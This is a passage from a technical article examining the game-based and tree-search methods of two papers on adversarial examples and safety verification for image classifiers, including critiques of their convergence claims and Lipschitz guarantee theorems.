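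Once the roles are assigned, the game becomes one of three simpler problems. Two helpers act as a single optimiser because both would make any decision the same way. Their game is therefore a shortest-path problem, in which the goal is to find the nearest image that the network gets wrong. Both papers point out that this game is not *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is not the other's loss.

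When the pixel player moves at random, the game is a *Markov decision process*, in which one decision-maker, here the feature player, picks actions and chance determines what follows. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, an early extension of Shapley's model to games without an end, notes that any such game reduces to a Markov decision process when one player is a dummy.

The game is a contest between two players only when the pixel player is an obstructer, and that contest is deterministic. One can solve it backwards, starting from the set of images that the network misclassifies. One adds an image to the set if the feature player can pick a feature for which every reply by the obstructer leads into the set, and repeats this until there are no more images to add. In the two-pixel game, no images are ever added, because lowering a pixel never turns an A into a B.

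### Why simple strategies are enough

A strategy may depend on the whole history of play and may choose moves at random. Both papers state, without proof, that the feature player has an optimal strategy that is *deterministic*, meaning that it never randomises, and *memoryless*, meaning that it depends only on the current state. Wicker and colleagues state this for all three kinds of pixel player, and Wu and colleagues state it for both of their games.

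Memory of earlier moves doesn't help, because an image's class and its distance from the original don't depend on the moves that led to it. Two plays that arrive at the same image therefore have the same prospects.

Randomising doesn't help either, because an average of several rewards is never better than the best of them. In some games a player has to randomise to avoid being predictable. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where the players choose at the same time. In the image game the pixel player sees the chosen feature before it replies, so the feature player gains nothing by being unpredictable.

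A proof can use a known theorem about *reachability games*, in which one player tries to reach a given set of states and the other tries to prevent it. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) restates the theorem that in a finite turn-based reachability game, even one with random transitions, both players have optimal strategies that are deterministic and memoryless.

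The image game gives different rewards for different errors, while a reachability game has only a win or a loss. Zielonka sets the conversion between them as an exercise, and it requires only a lottery at the end of the game. In the two-pixel game, an error one step away would give a reward of 10, the largest possible, so dividing by 10 puts every reward between 0 and 1. The reward for the error at distance 0.5 then becomes 0.2 instead of 2, and a 20% chance of winning can replace it. The expected payoff is the same, so the theorem applies. The theorem also requires a value for endless play, which is 0 in Zielonka's version.

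The result leaves a finite number of strategies to consider, but that number can be very large. In the two-pixel game, the feature player chooses between two features at each of the 50 grid inputs that are not errors, which gives $2^{50}$ strategies, about a quadrillion. Depending on the pixel player's role, a shortest-path search, a linear program or the backward method avoids trying them one by one and takes time polynomial in the number of states.

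For photographs, the game has too many states to solve exactly. Wu and colleagues show that for a given number of entries, the number of states grows only polynomially with $d/\tau$, the number of steps that fit within the limit. But it grows exponentially with the number of entries, so the software explores only part of the game by tree search.

### Cooperation and competition in the 2020 game

In Wu and colleagues' version of the game, the pixel player always looks for the nearest error, and the feature player either cooperates or competes.

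If the feature player cooperates, the value of the game is the distance to the nearest adversarial example among the grid inputs. This holds because, for every grid input, some play reaches it. A play can head for the nearest adversarial example by moving each entry step by step towards its value there. No image along the way is farther from the original than that example, so the play stays within the limit and cannot end early at a worse result. The cooperative value is thus the maximum safe radius as measured on the grid. It can exceed the true radius; for example, it can be 0.5 when the true radius is 0.45.

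If the feature player competes, it tries to make the error as distant as possible or to prevent it. This resembles the 2018 game with an obstructer, but with the roles swapped, so the player defending the network's answer now chooses features and the attacker chooses pixels.

In the two-pixel game, the feature player's best strategy is to pick pixel 2 every time. With pixel 1 fixed at 0.2, the image is still classified as A even when pixel 2 is fully white, so the pixel player cannot reach an error. Its best option is to raise pixel 2 seven times, which takes the image to distance 0.7 and ends the play outside the limit. The cooperative game found an error at distance 0.5 on the same image. Both results are correct, because the cooperative game models an attacker who may change anything, while this game models one who may change only what an opponent selects.

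Wu and colleagues designed the competitive game to measure *feature robustness*. They define it by alternating between the two choices:

$$\mathrm{FR}(\alpha_m)=\max_{\lambda}\;\min_{\alpha_{m+1}}\big\{\|\alpha_m-\alpha_{m+1}\|_k+\mathrm{FR}(\alpha_{m+1})\big\}$$

The maximum is over features, and the minimum is over images within distance $d$ of the original that differ from $\alpha_m$ only inside the chosen feature. Once $\alpha_m$ is an adversarial example, the value is 0. If no change inside the chosen feature can cause an error within that distance, the feature's value is slightly more than $d$.

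A picture of a cat illustrates a simpler version of the game, in which the opponent picks one feature and stays with it. Under L0, changing two pixels is enough to cause an error if the pixels can be anywhere in the image. If they must all be in one feature, it takes three in the sky, three in the cat, four in the trees or five in the grass. The maximum safe radius is therefore 2, and the feature robustness is 5, the figure for the grass, which is the most robust feature.

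Given a search limit $d$ and an attacker's budget $d'$ no larger than $d$, Wu and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Condition | What follows | In the cat picture |
|---|---|---|
| FR > $d$ | Some features are robust: changes confined to them cause no error within $d$ | $d$ = 4: changes to the grass alone are harmless |
| FR ≤ $d'$ ≤ $d$ | The budget is enough for an error, however one restricts the features | $d$ = 10, $d'$ = 7: every feature is fragile |
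| MSR ≤ $d'$ < FR ≤ $d$ | Errors are *controllable*: they exist within the budget, but a suitable restriction prevents them | $d$ = 10, $d'$ = 4: restricting changes to the grass prevents errors |

If the perturbation budget is below the maximum safe radius (MSR), no perturbation within it causes a misclassification. The two-pixel game belongs in the first row, with pixel 2 as the robust feature.

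Feature robustness is never smaller than the maximum safe radius, and the two are equal if a single feature covers the whole image, since the opponent then has no choice to make. A high feature robustness is reassuring only if something restricts where changes can occur. An attacker who can alter any pixel of the cat picture needs to change two pixels, however robust the grass is.

Wu and colleagues also state as a theorem that the value of the competitive game equals feature robustness on the grid. Their definitions don't support this. The definition of feature robustness lets the attacker make a change of any size inside the chosen feature before the opponent chooses again, whereas in the game the opponent chooses again after every step.

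The game can give a different value from the definition of feature robustness. Suppose both pixels again start at 0.2, with steps of 0.1 and the L1 distance, but a different network errs as soon as either pixel reaches 0.5. By the definition, feature robustness is 0.3, because the attacker can raise whichever pixel the opponent picks by the full 0.3. In the game, the feature player can avoid choosing a pixel at 0.4 until both pixels are at 0.4. The next upward step then causes an error at distance 0.5.

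The definition and the game also measure length differently. The definition adds up the lengths of successive changes, while the game's reward is the straight-line distance between the first and last images. These agree under L1 as long as no entry reverses direction, but not under L2, where changing two pixels by 0.1 each, one after the other, gives a total length of 0.2 and a distance of about 0.14.

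The theorem about the cooperative game doesn't have these problems, because in that game the feature player has no reason to interrupt a good attack, and the definition also uses the straight distance. The competitive value still has a clear meaning. It is the distance at which an attacker can force an error when an opponent redirects the attack after every step, and it can differ from the feature robustness that Wu and colleagues define.

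## Searching the game tree for small adversarial examples

Finding the best play in the image game requires searching a tree. The original image is at the root, each branch is a move, and each path down the tree is a possible play. With $n$ possible moves at each turn and $h$ moves in the longest play, the tree has about $n^h$ nodes. Both game papers estimate roughly $1000^{20}$ nodes ($10^{60}$) for small images such as MNIST digits and $50{,}000^{100}$ (about $10^{470}$) for ImageNet photographs. At a billion nodes per second, the smaller tree would take more than $10^{43}$ years to search.

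These estimates are rough and probably too low. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, not 1,000. Wicker and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a pinwheel that took 287 pixel changes to misclassify, well over 100. If the players can undo moves, plays can be arbitrarily long and the tree is infinite.

The tree also contains many duplicates, because the same changes in a different order lead to the same image. In the two-pixel game there are 1,024 sequences of five moves, but only 43 images within five steps of the original. For a photograph, merging the duplicates still leaves far too many states for the standard exact methods (linear programming, value iteration and policy iteration), which compute a value for every state. Both papers therefore use Monte Carlo tree search instead.

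### The four stages of an iteration

Monte Carlo tree search stores only the part of the tree that it has visited. For each node $j$, it records the number of visits $n_j$ and the total reward $r_j$ from plays that passed through the node. It repeats four stages: selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation.

*Selection* starts at the root and moves down the stored tree, choosing one child at each node. The choice resembles a gambling problem. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts, and has to divide a supply of coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that have had too few coins to judge. In 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, applied a known solution to this problem, the UCB1 rule, at every node of a search tree. They named the result UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". At a node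 with $n$ visits, the rule picks the child with the highest value of

$$\frac{r_j}{n_j}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}}$$

The first term is the child's average reward. The second is an uncertainty bonus, which shrinks as the search visits the child and grows slowly as it visits the child's siblings. The search can therefore select a child because its average reward is high or because it has had few visits relative to its siblings.

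When selection reaches a node with no stored children, *expansion* adds them. *Simulation* then plays the game from each new child to the end with random moves, which gives a reward. *Backpropagation* adds that reward to the total of every node on the path back to the root and increases each node's visit count by one.

### Three iterations on two pixels

The two-pixel game starts at (0.2, 0.2) and moves in steps of 0.1. Its nearest grid error is (0.7, 0.2), at distance 0.5. The 2018 reward is the inverse of the distance, so this error earns 2. An error at distance 0.6 earns 1.67, and a play that leaves the neighbourhood at distance 0.7 earns 1.43.

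We can keep the tree small by treating the choice of feature and the choice of direction as one move. The root then has four children: raise pixel 1, lower pixel 1, raise pixel 2, and lower pixel 2. The table shows three iterations of the search, with invented outcomes for the random plays.

| After | Child of the root | Visits | Average reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 | Raise pixel 1 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
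| | Each of the other three | 1 | 1.43 | 1.67 | 3.09 |
| Iteration 2 | Raise pixel 1 | 5 | 1.59 | 0.91 | 2.50 |
| | Each of the other three | 1 | 1.43 | 2.04 | 3.47 |
| Iteration 3 | Raise pixel 1 | 5 | 1.59 | 1.00 | 2.59 |
| | Raise pixel 2 | 5 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 2.43 |
| | Lower pixel 1 or lower pixel 2 | 1 | 1.43 | 2.23 | 3.66 |

In iteration 1, the search adds the four children and plays once from each. The play that begins by raising pixel 1 happens to end in an error at (0.6, 0.4), at distance 0.6, and the other three leave the neighbourhood. Raising pixel 1 now has the highest total.

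Iteration 2 therefore goes to (0.3, 0.2), adds its four children and plays from each. One of these plays keeps raising pixel 1 and ends at (0.7, 0.2), the nearest error. The other three earn 1.43.

The search has now found the best possible answer but cannot detect this. Raising pixel 1 has had five visits and the other moves one each, so the other moves have larger bonuses, and iteration 3 tries one of them, raising pixel 2. If all later plays from the other moves also earn 1.43, the search returns to raising pixel 1 in iteration 6.

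### Committing to a move or keeping the root

The 2018 search runs from the current root until a time limit, then makes the child with the highest average reward the new root and continues from there. It never returns to that child's siblings.

This can prevent the search from finding the nearest error. Some kinds of move could undo an earlier bad one, but the moves in the 2018 experiments set a pixel to 0 or 1, so they can't restore a grey value. In the two-pixel image, setting pixel 1 to 1 causes an error after a single change. If the search commits to changing pixel 2 instead, that pixel can never go back to 0.2, so every error the search then finds has at least two changed pixels.

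Choosing by average can also lead to the wrong branch. Suppose four plays through one branch earn 2, 1.43, 1.43 and 1.43, and four plays through another earn 1.67 each. The second branch has the higher average (1.67 against 1.57), but the nearest error is in the first. When both players cooperate, they can always repeat the best play, so the other three don't matter. Researchers have met the same problem in automated planning, where a program looks for a series of actions that reaches a goal. Wissow and Asai (2023) recount in *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* that Schulte and Keller found averaging "rather odd" for planning and proposed passing the lowest cost up the tree instead.

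It isn't clear how much commitment affected the published results. Wicker and colleagues report a limit of 20 seconds for the whole search and 60 seconds for each move. Their pseudocode checks the overall limit only between moves, so there was time to commit to one move, or to three if they swapped the two numbers by mistake. But their MNIST adversarial examples change 14 pixels on average, so most of those changes must have come from moves below the root, including the random plays. The pseudocode returns the current root, but the text describes a program that keeps track of the smallest severity so far, and the program presumably returned that instead.

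Wu and colleagues removed the commitment. Their search keeps the original image at the root throughout. In the cooperative game, each node also stores the nearest result from any play below it, so a good result cannot get lost in an average. Averages still influence which branches the search visits. Here $r_j$ is a sum of distances and not of inverse distances, and each child gets a weight

$$v_j=\frac{d\,n_j}{r_j}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}}$$

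where $d$ is the distance limit. The search then picks a child at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

This preference is weak. After iteration 1 in the two-pixel game, the weight is 2.67 for raising pixel 1 and 2.52 for each of the other three moves. The 2018 rule would pick raising pixel 1 with certainty, but the 2020 rule picks it 26% of the time, barely more than the 25% of a uniform random choice. More visits don't strengthen the preference much. If one child's average distance settles at 0.5 and its only sibling's at 0.6, the better child ends up with about 55% of the visits however long the search runs. Under UCB1, the worse child's share would shrink towards zero. An image has hundreds or thousands of possible moves with similar averages, so the 2020 selection is probably close to random there, although it has the advantage of never abandoning a branch.

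### What "asymptotically optimal" promises

Both papers describe the search as asymptotically optimal, meaning that it converges to the best solution when the game tree is fully explored. Any search that eventually visits every node has this property, regardless of the order. The guarantee applies only to exhaustive search, which the size of the tree rules out. It also requires a finite tree, so the game must limit the number of moves or ban undoing them.

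A weaker reading of asymptotic optimality is that the chance of having found the nearest error approaches 100% as the search continues, but this is also true of purely random play. In the two-pixel game, a random play goes straight to the nearest error once in 1,024 attempts, so repeated attempts will find it. If the nearest error on an MNIST digit required changing 14 particular pixels, each in the right direction, a random play would go straight to it about once in $10^{34}$ attempts. Random play would be useless there, even though it is asymptotically optimal. The tree search improves on random play only if it finds the error sooner, which depends on how well its selection rule works.

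### Rewards on the wrong scale

The UCB1 bonus assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Wissow and Asai explain that if rewards can be as large as $c$, the bonus must be multiplied by $c$. Neither game paper does this, although the inverse of a distance exceeds 1 whenever the distance is below 1. An error at an L2 distance of 0.1 gives a reward of 10, which makes the bonus too small by comparison to send the search to untested branches. In the 2020 rule, the first term is at least 1 whenever a child's average distance is within the limit.

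The L0 distance, used in the 2018 comparison with other attacks, has the opposite problem. At least one entry must change, so rewards never exceed 1 and the assumption holds, but the rewards are bunched near 0. Errors with 10 and 14 changed pixels give rewards of 0.100 and 0.071, a difference of 0.029. If the parent has had 100,000 visits, a child needs about 28,000 before its bonus is that small. Until then, the bonus outweighs this difference in reward, and the search spreads its visits almost evenly.

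Dividing every reward by the largest possible one would satisfy the assumption for any distance, but it would also squeeze the rewards together. Wissow and Asai instead scale each branch's bonus by the standard deviation of the results in that branch, so the bonus adapts to the scale of the rewards. On planning problems, this did better than the same tree search with UCB1. The method might also work for the cooperative image game because, as in planning, moves have deterministic outcomes and the range of rewards is unknown beforehand.

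### How fast the search converges

Kocsis and Szepesvári state a theorem that, in games of limited length with rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that UCT picks the wrong move at the root goes to zero at a polynomial rate if the bonus is multiplied by the length of the game. They left out most of the proofs for lack of space. In their tests on random two-player game trees, the number of iterations needed grew roughly with the square root of the number of leaves. If the same held for images, the search would still need about $10^{30}$ iterations on a small image.

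The proof turned out to have a gap, which Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, identified. It needs the average reward at a node to settle down about as quickly as an average of independent draws. But the rewards at a node depend on choices further down the tree, which depend in turn on earlier rewards. Shah and colleagues repaired the theorem by replacing the logarithmic bonus with a larger one, proportional to

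$$\frac{n^{1/4}}{n_j^{1/2}}$$

For a child with 100 of its parent's 10,000 visits, the old bonus is 0.43 and the new one is 1, before any constant factor. With the new bonus, the error from limited search shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of simulations, so halving that error takes four times as many simulations.

That rate leaves out a factor that depends on the depth of the tree and can be enormous. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a bad case in which the search can either stop or go on at each of $D$ steps. With $D=10$, stopping at once earns 0.9, stopping one step later earns 0.8, and so on down to 0, while going on every time earns 1. Until the search finds that last path, going on earns it less than 0.9, so it returns to stopping at once for a long time. With the polynomial bonus, the number of visits needed at one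 level grows as the square of the number needed at the level below, so the total is doubly exponential in $D$. With the usual logarithmic bonus, the total is far larger, a tower of exponentials whose height grows with $D$.

The original proof contained an error, which Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected without changing the conclusion. At depth 30, their formula for the polynomial bonus gives at least $2^{256}$ plays, about $10^{77}$, before the search first reaches the best reward. The complete binary tree has only about a billion leaves, so simply going through all of them would be much faster. (Their own example, $2^{1024}$ plays at depth 25, doesn't follow from the formula, which gives $2^{16}$. They seem to have used natural logarithms where the formula has base 2.)

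The image game could contain similar traps. The nearest error might require a particular combination of pixels, while most random plays that change only some of them end badly. But the bad case doesn't apply directly, because it assumes that every play follows the bonus rule to the end, whereas the image search finishes its plays with random moves. Orseau and Munos also point out that when moves are deterministic, as they are in the image game, a search can avoid the trap by never visiting the same final state twice. The planning searches that Wissow and Asai describe do something similar by locking a node once all its children are locked. The search procedures in the two game papers don't include this step.

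Worst cases are also a poor guide to typical ones. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) makes this point about the board game Go, which UCT played well with far fewer iterations than the worst-case theory would require. Images may be just as favourable, but only experiments could show it.

*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis by Shah and colleagues to searches that avoid risk, but it still assumes bounded costs, a fixed maximum number of moves and a polynomial bonus. One could adapt the image game to meet these conditions. But as published, the 2018 search uses the logarithmic bonus and commits to moves, and the 2020 search picks children in proportion to their weights, so these convergence theorems cover neither version.

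### When the search stops

Since full exploration is impossible, both papers let the user set a time limit or apply a rule called *1/ε-convergence*, which stops the search when its best result has not improved for $\lceil 1/\epsilon \rceil$ iterations. Wicker and colleagues use values of $\epsilon$ such as 0.1 and 0.05, which correspond to 10 and 20 iterations.

Here ε only sets how long the search waits for an improvement before it stops. It is not an error tolerance, as it usually is in numerical work, so setting ε to 0.05 does not guarantee that the result is within 0.05 of the true radius. Suppose that a nearer adversarial example exists and that each iteration has a 1% chance of finding it. The chance that 20 iterations all miss it is $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, so the search will probably stop too early. We also can't tell from a run without improvement how much nearer the missed example might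 be.

The rule is somewhat less hasty than it sounds, because an iteration can involve a lot of work. Dividing a CIFAR-10 image into ten equal features gives each feature about 307 entries. Each entry can go up or down, so expanding a node where the pixel player is to move adds about 614 children, and the search plays a random game from every one. Wu and colleagues report that an iteration typically takes minutes. Twenty iterations can include thousands of random games, but these are still a tiny sample of the tree.

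### The upper bound

Any adversarial example that the search returns puts an upper bound on the maximum safe radius, whatever the search's weaknesses. The result is worth checking with one query, because a play that leaves the neighbourhood without finding an error also ends with an image and a distance.

The 2020 search never replaces its stored result with a more distant one, so its upper bound on the safe radius never gets worse, though it may stay the same for a long time. The search does not measure how far this bound is above the true radius, so Wu and colleagues use a different algorithm, A* search, to approach the radius from below.

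The upper bound for the competitive game, in which the feature player tries to prevent errors, is less secure. "Feature-guided black-box safety verification of neural networks with stochastic games" states that the search result is never below the value of that game, but the proof relies on random plays, and a feature player that moves at random defends badly. In the two-pixel game, the competitive value is 0.7, because the feature player can pick pixel 2 every time. Suppose the first random play after choosing pixel 1 ends in an error at 0.5, and the first one after choosing pixel 2 later switches to pixel 1 and ends in an error at 0.6. The search stores the larger number, 0.6, as an upper bound on the value, which is actually 0.7. A user would wrongly conclude that no restriction on the features can prevent an error within 0.6.

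In their experiments, Wu and colleagues keep a separate upper bound for each feature and take the largest. The result is a sound upper bound for the simpler game in which the opponent picks one feature and stays with it, provided the search has found an error for every feature by changing only that feature. Anyone can also verify these errors with one query per feature.

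## When checking a grid proves that no error exists

A proof that no error exists near a given input must also cover the nearby inputs that nobody has queried, and both game papers rely on a Lipschitz constant for this.

### What a single query proves

For a class $c$, the *Lipschitz constant* is a number $\hbar_c$ such that, for every pair of inputs,

$$|N(\alpha',c)-N(\alpha,c)|\;\le\;\hbar_c\,\|\alpha'-\alpha\|_k$$

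If $\hbar_c$ is 2, two images at distance 0.1 can differ by at most 0.2 in their confidence for $c$. Any larger constant also satisfies the inequality, so a valid constant can be larger than necessary.

The constant depends on the distance measure. In the two-pixel game, the confidence in class B is $(2x_1+x_2)/3$. Under L1, changing only pixel 1 moves this confidence the most, by 2/3 of the distance. The confidence in class A is 1 minus that in B, so both classes have a constant of 2/3. Under L-infinity, both pixels can change by the full distance at once, so both constants are 1.

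Earlier work that both game papers cite showed that most known types of layer have a Lipschitz constant, so ordinary image classifiers have one too. Both papers state that every network with bounded inputs has one, but bounded inputs are not enough on their own. For example, the square root function has no Lipschitz constant between 0 and 1, because its slope grows without limit near 0. Finding a valid constant for a particular network is a separate problem.

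The other ingredient is the *confidence margin*, the network's confidence in its chosen class minus its confidence in the runner-up:

$$g(\alpha)=\min_{c\neq N(\alpha)}\{N(\alpha,N(\alpha))-N(\alpha,c)\}$$

One query is enough to compute it. Suppose the network puts an image in class A. Moving a distance $t$ away from the image can lower the confidence in A by at most $\hbar_A t$ and raise the confidence in a rival class $c$ by at most $\hbar_c t$. The gap between them therefore closes by at most $(\hbar_A+\hbar_c)\,t$, and no rival can overtake A at any distance below

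$$r(\alpha)=\frac{g(\alpha)}{\max_{c\neq N(\alpha)}\big(\hbar_{N(\alpha)}+\hbar_c\big)}$$

Wu and colleagues prove this as a lemma and use it to guide their search for lower bounds. On its own, it is also the simplest safety certificate available. In the two-pixel game, the confidences at the original image are 0.8 and 0.2, so the margin is 0.6. The two constants sum to 4/3, so the certificate is 0.6 ÷ (4/3) = 0.45, which equals the safe radius.

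The two-pixel network changes at the same rate everywhere, and raising pixel 1 closes the margin at exactly the rate the constants allow. But the rate varies in a real network, and a constant has to allow for the steepest place in the entire input space, so the certificate will usually be far smaller than the true radius.

The formula can also give a smaller value than necessary when there are more than two classes, because it combines the smallest margin with the largest constant even if they belong to different rivals. With confidences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and constants of 1, 1 and 3, it gives 0.5/4 = 0.125. Treating each rival separately gives 0.5/2 = 0.25 for one and 0.6/4 = 0.15 for the other, so the network is safe up to 0.15.

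### Adding more queries

We can prove more by querying more inputs and drawing a certificate around each. If the network gives all of them the same class as the original input, and the certificates together cover the region, then the region contains no error.

The game papers use the grid inputs for this, since those are the inputs the game can reach. If perfect play finds no error within distance $d$, every grid input in the region is safe. To rule out errors between them, Wicker and colleagues define an input as a *misclassification aggregator* for a radius $\beta$ if an error anywhere within $\beta$ of it implies that the input is itself an error. So if the network classifies an aggregator correctly, it also classifies everything within $\beta$ of it correctly.

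Control engineers use the same argument. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021) studies functions whose sign separates the safe states of a controlled system from the unsafe ones. One of its proofs uses values at sample points to show that such a function is at most zero throughout a region. Every point in the region must lie within $\epsilon$ of a sample, the function must be at most $-\gamma$ at each sample, and its Lipschitz constant near each sample, times $\epsilon$, must not exceed $\gamma$. These local constants can be much smaller than a constant for the whole space.

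A proof of this kind can fail either because the balls around the samples don't cover the region or because the margin at some sample is too small for its ball. The 2018 theorem has problems with both the coverage and the margins.

### The 2018 theorem

Wicker and colleagues assume a network with a Lipschitz constant $\hbar$ under the L1 distance. They define $\ell$ as the smallest change in confidence that can accompany a change of class:

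$$\ell=\min\{\,|N(\alpha',N(\alpha))-N(\alpha,N(\alpha))| \;:\; N(\alpha')\neq N(\alpha)\,\}$$

The paper's theorem is that if $\tau\le 2\ell/\hbar$ and no grid input within distance $d$ is an error, then no input within $d$ is an error. Two inputs in different classes differ in confidence by at least $\ell$, so they are at least $\ell/\hbar$ apart. Since $\tau/2$ is at most $\ell/\hbar$, no error can lie within $\tau/2$ of a correctly classified grid input. The balls of radius $\tau/2$ around the grid inputs cover the region, which according to the proof follows from the definitions.

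The L1 balls of radius $\tau/2$ around the grid points cover the input space only if the input has a single entry. With two pixels, the grid divides the plane into squares of side $\tau$. The centre of a square differs from each corner by $\tau/2$ in both pixels, so its L1 distance from each corner is $\tau$, twice the radius of the balls. An L1 ball in the plane is a diamond, and one of radius $\tau/2$ has area $\tau^2/2$. There is one diamond for each square of area $\tau^2$, so half of the plane is uncovered.

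The gaps grow quickly with the number of entries. In $n$ dimensions, an L1 ball of radius $\tau/2$ has volume $\tau^n/n!$, so the balls fill a fraction $1/n!$ of the space. This fraction is a sixth for three entries, less than a millionth for ten, and about one part in $10^{1930}$ for the 784 entries of an MNIST digit.

An error can lie in such a gap. Suppose another network also has two pixels, with the original image again at (0.2, 0.2), steps of 0.1 and the L1 distance. Its margin of class A over class B is the distance from (0.45, 0.25) minus 0.04, capped at 1, so the network answers B only within 0.04 of that point. Each class has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2.

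The island lies at the centre of a grid square, 0.1 from each corner. No error lies within 0.05 of any grid input, so every grid input is a misclassification aggregator for $\tau/2$. No grid input is itself an error either. These two facts satisfy the conditions of a more general theorem in the same paper, from which Wicker and colleagues derive the one with $\ell$. The general theorem would imply that the network is safe at every distance, but the island begins 0.26 from the original image.

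This fault is easy to repair, since Wicker and colleagues remark that the balls may use another distance as long as they cover the region. Under L-infinity a ball is a cube, and cubes of radius $\tau/2$ around the grid inputs fill the space exactly. With this choice the Lipschitz constant must also be for L-infinity, which can make it up to $n$ times as large.

The problem with $\ell$ is more serious, because $\ell$ is zero for every network that the theorem is meant for. To see why, take an image from one class and fade it gradually into an image from another. Somewhere along the way the network's answer changes. Two images just before and just after that point are almost identical, and since the network has a Lipschitz constant, its confidences for them are almost identical too. We can choose the pair as close together as we like, so no positive number is a lower limit on the difference.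 (Strictly, $\ell$ should be an infimum, since the pairs may approach zero without reaching it.)

In the two-pixel game, the network puts (0.65, 0.2) in class A, because the scores tie there, and (0.6501, 0.2) in class B. The confidence in A changes by less than 0.0001 between these inputs. With $\ell=0$, the theorem requires a step size of at most zero, which no grid has. This problem affects every network except those that give every possible input the same class.

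Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating $\ell$ from the images in the training and test sets. The estimate will typically be positive, because a data set is unlikely to contain two nearly identical images on opposite sides of a class boundary. But any positive estimate is too high, so a step size based on it carries no guarantee. They also mention computing $\ell$ with a method that has provable guarantees. Such a method would have to return zero.

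Digital images don't form a continuum, so $\ell$ can be positive if each entry has 256 levels. But we can still turn one image into another of a different class by changing one entry by one level at a time, and at some point a single change alters the class. The images before and after that change are 1/255 apart, so $\ell$ is less than $\hbar/255$ and the theorem requires $\tau$ to be less than 2/255. The only whole number of levels below that limit is one. The grid then contains every digital image in the region, so checking all of them shows whether an error exists without the theorem.

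If $\alpha$ is fixed as the image under test, $\ell$ is positive, but a grid can meet the theorem's condition and still miss an error. For the island network, the confidence in A is 0.63 at the original image and 0.5 at the edge of the island, so $\ell$ would be 0.13 and the theorem would allow steps of up to about 0.52. A grid with steps of 0.1 meets that condition but misses the island.

Neither fault affects the adversarial examples in the 2018 paper, because the experiments didn't use the theorem. But the faults invalidate the paper's guarantee that a completed search proves safety if it finds no errors.

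### The 2020 condition

All three people who wrote the 2018 paper also worked on the 2020 paper, which replaces both faulty parts of the argument. Wu and colleagues say the 2020 paper extends the earlier work and adds detailed proofs, but they don't present the new conditions as a correction.

They use balls large enough to cover the space. For $n$ entries, the radius is

$$\rho_\tau=\tfrac12\,(n\tau^k)^{1/k}$$

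The radius is $n\tau/2$ for L1, $\sqrt{n}\,\tau/2$ for L2 and $\tau/2$ for L-infinity. For an MNIST digit, which has $n = 784$ pixels, the radii are 392, 14 and 0.5 grid steps.

Their proof that these balls suffice has a gap, but the result is right. They observe that the corners of a grid cell are at most $2\rho_\tau$ apart and conclude that every point in the cell is within $\rho_\tau$ of some corner. That inference doesn't hold for all shapes. For example, the centre of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1 is about 0.58 from each corner. The conclusion does hold for a grid cell, because rounding each entry of a point to its nearest grid value changes that entry by at most $\tau/2$. The point is therefore at most $(n(\tau/2)^k)^{1/k}=\rho_\tau$ from the resulting corner.

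In place of $\ell$, Wu and colleagues use the margin at each grid input. For every grid input $\alpha'$ in the region, they require

$$\rho_\tau\;\le\;\frac{g(\alpha')}{\max_{c\neq N(\alpha')}\big(\hbar_{N(\alpha')}+\hbar_c\big)}$$

The right-hand side is the one-query certificate $r(\alpha')$, so the condition holds when the certificate around every grid input is at least as large as the ball that the covering needs. The condition is sound, and a tester can check it from the network's outputs and the constants, but a coarse grid that fails it proves nothing.

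The condition correctly fails for the island network when the grid has steps of 0.1. The margin at each corner of the island's square is 0.06, and the constants add up to 1, so the certificate is also 0.06, which is smaller than the covering radius of 0.1. With steps of 0.05, the centre of the island is a grid input, so the search can find the error.

The covering lemma leaves a small gap near the edge of the region. It uses only grid inputs inside the region, but the grid input nearest to a point near the edge can lie outside. For the image (0.2, 0.2) under L2, with steps of 0.1 and $d=0.1$, the region contains five grid inputs, the original and its four neighbours. The point (0.27, 0.27) is in the region, at distance 0.099 from the original, but the nearest of the five is 0.076 away and the covering radius is only 0.071. The tester can fix this by also checking grid inputs up to $\rho_\tau$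 beyond $d$. With two pixels and the L1 distance, the gap does not occur if $d$ is a whole number of steps and the grid lines up with the limits at 0 and 1.

Wu and colleagues exclude the L0 distance from their guarantees because an image between grid inputs can differ from all of them in every entry, however small the grid's steps are. No grid is therefore fine enough to cover every image under L0. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) does guarantee safety under L0, for all changes to at most a given number of pixels, by combining grid search with a Lipschitz constant. Such a guarantee can work if one fixes which pixels change and measures the distance between their values with something other than L0. With three changed pixels, the grid has only three dimensions, but the tester must repeat the check for every set of three pixels.

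### Why the theorem doesn't bracket the safe radius

From this condition, Wu and colleagues derive an error bound. If $\mathrm{FMSR}$ is the distance to the nearest error among the grid inputs, then

$$\mathrm{FMSR}-\rho_\tau\;\le\;\mathrm{MSR}\;\le\;\mathrm{FMSR}$$

The condition almost never holds when an error exists, so this result can rarely be used to measure the safe radius within a known tolerance. If the condition did hold, with the nearest grid error at 0.5 and a covering radius of 0.1, the safe radius would lie between 0.4 and 0.5.

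Suppose a class boundary runs through the region, and let $b$ be a point on it, away from the rim. Two classes tie for the highest confidence at $b$, so the margin there is zero. The grid input nearest to $b$ is at most $\rho_\tau$ away, so the margin at that input is at most $\rho_\tau$ times the sum of the constants. The condition requires the margin there to be at least that much, so it must be exactly equal. This is possible only if $b$ is exactly $\rho_\tau$ from its nearest grid inputs and the margin grows at the maximum rate all the way to them.

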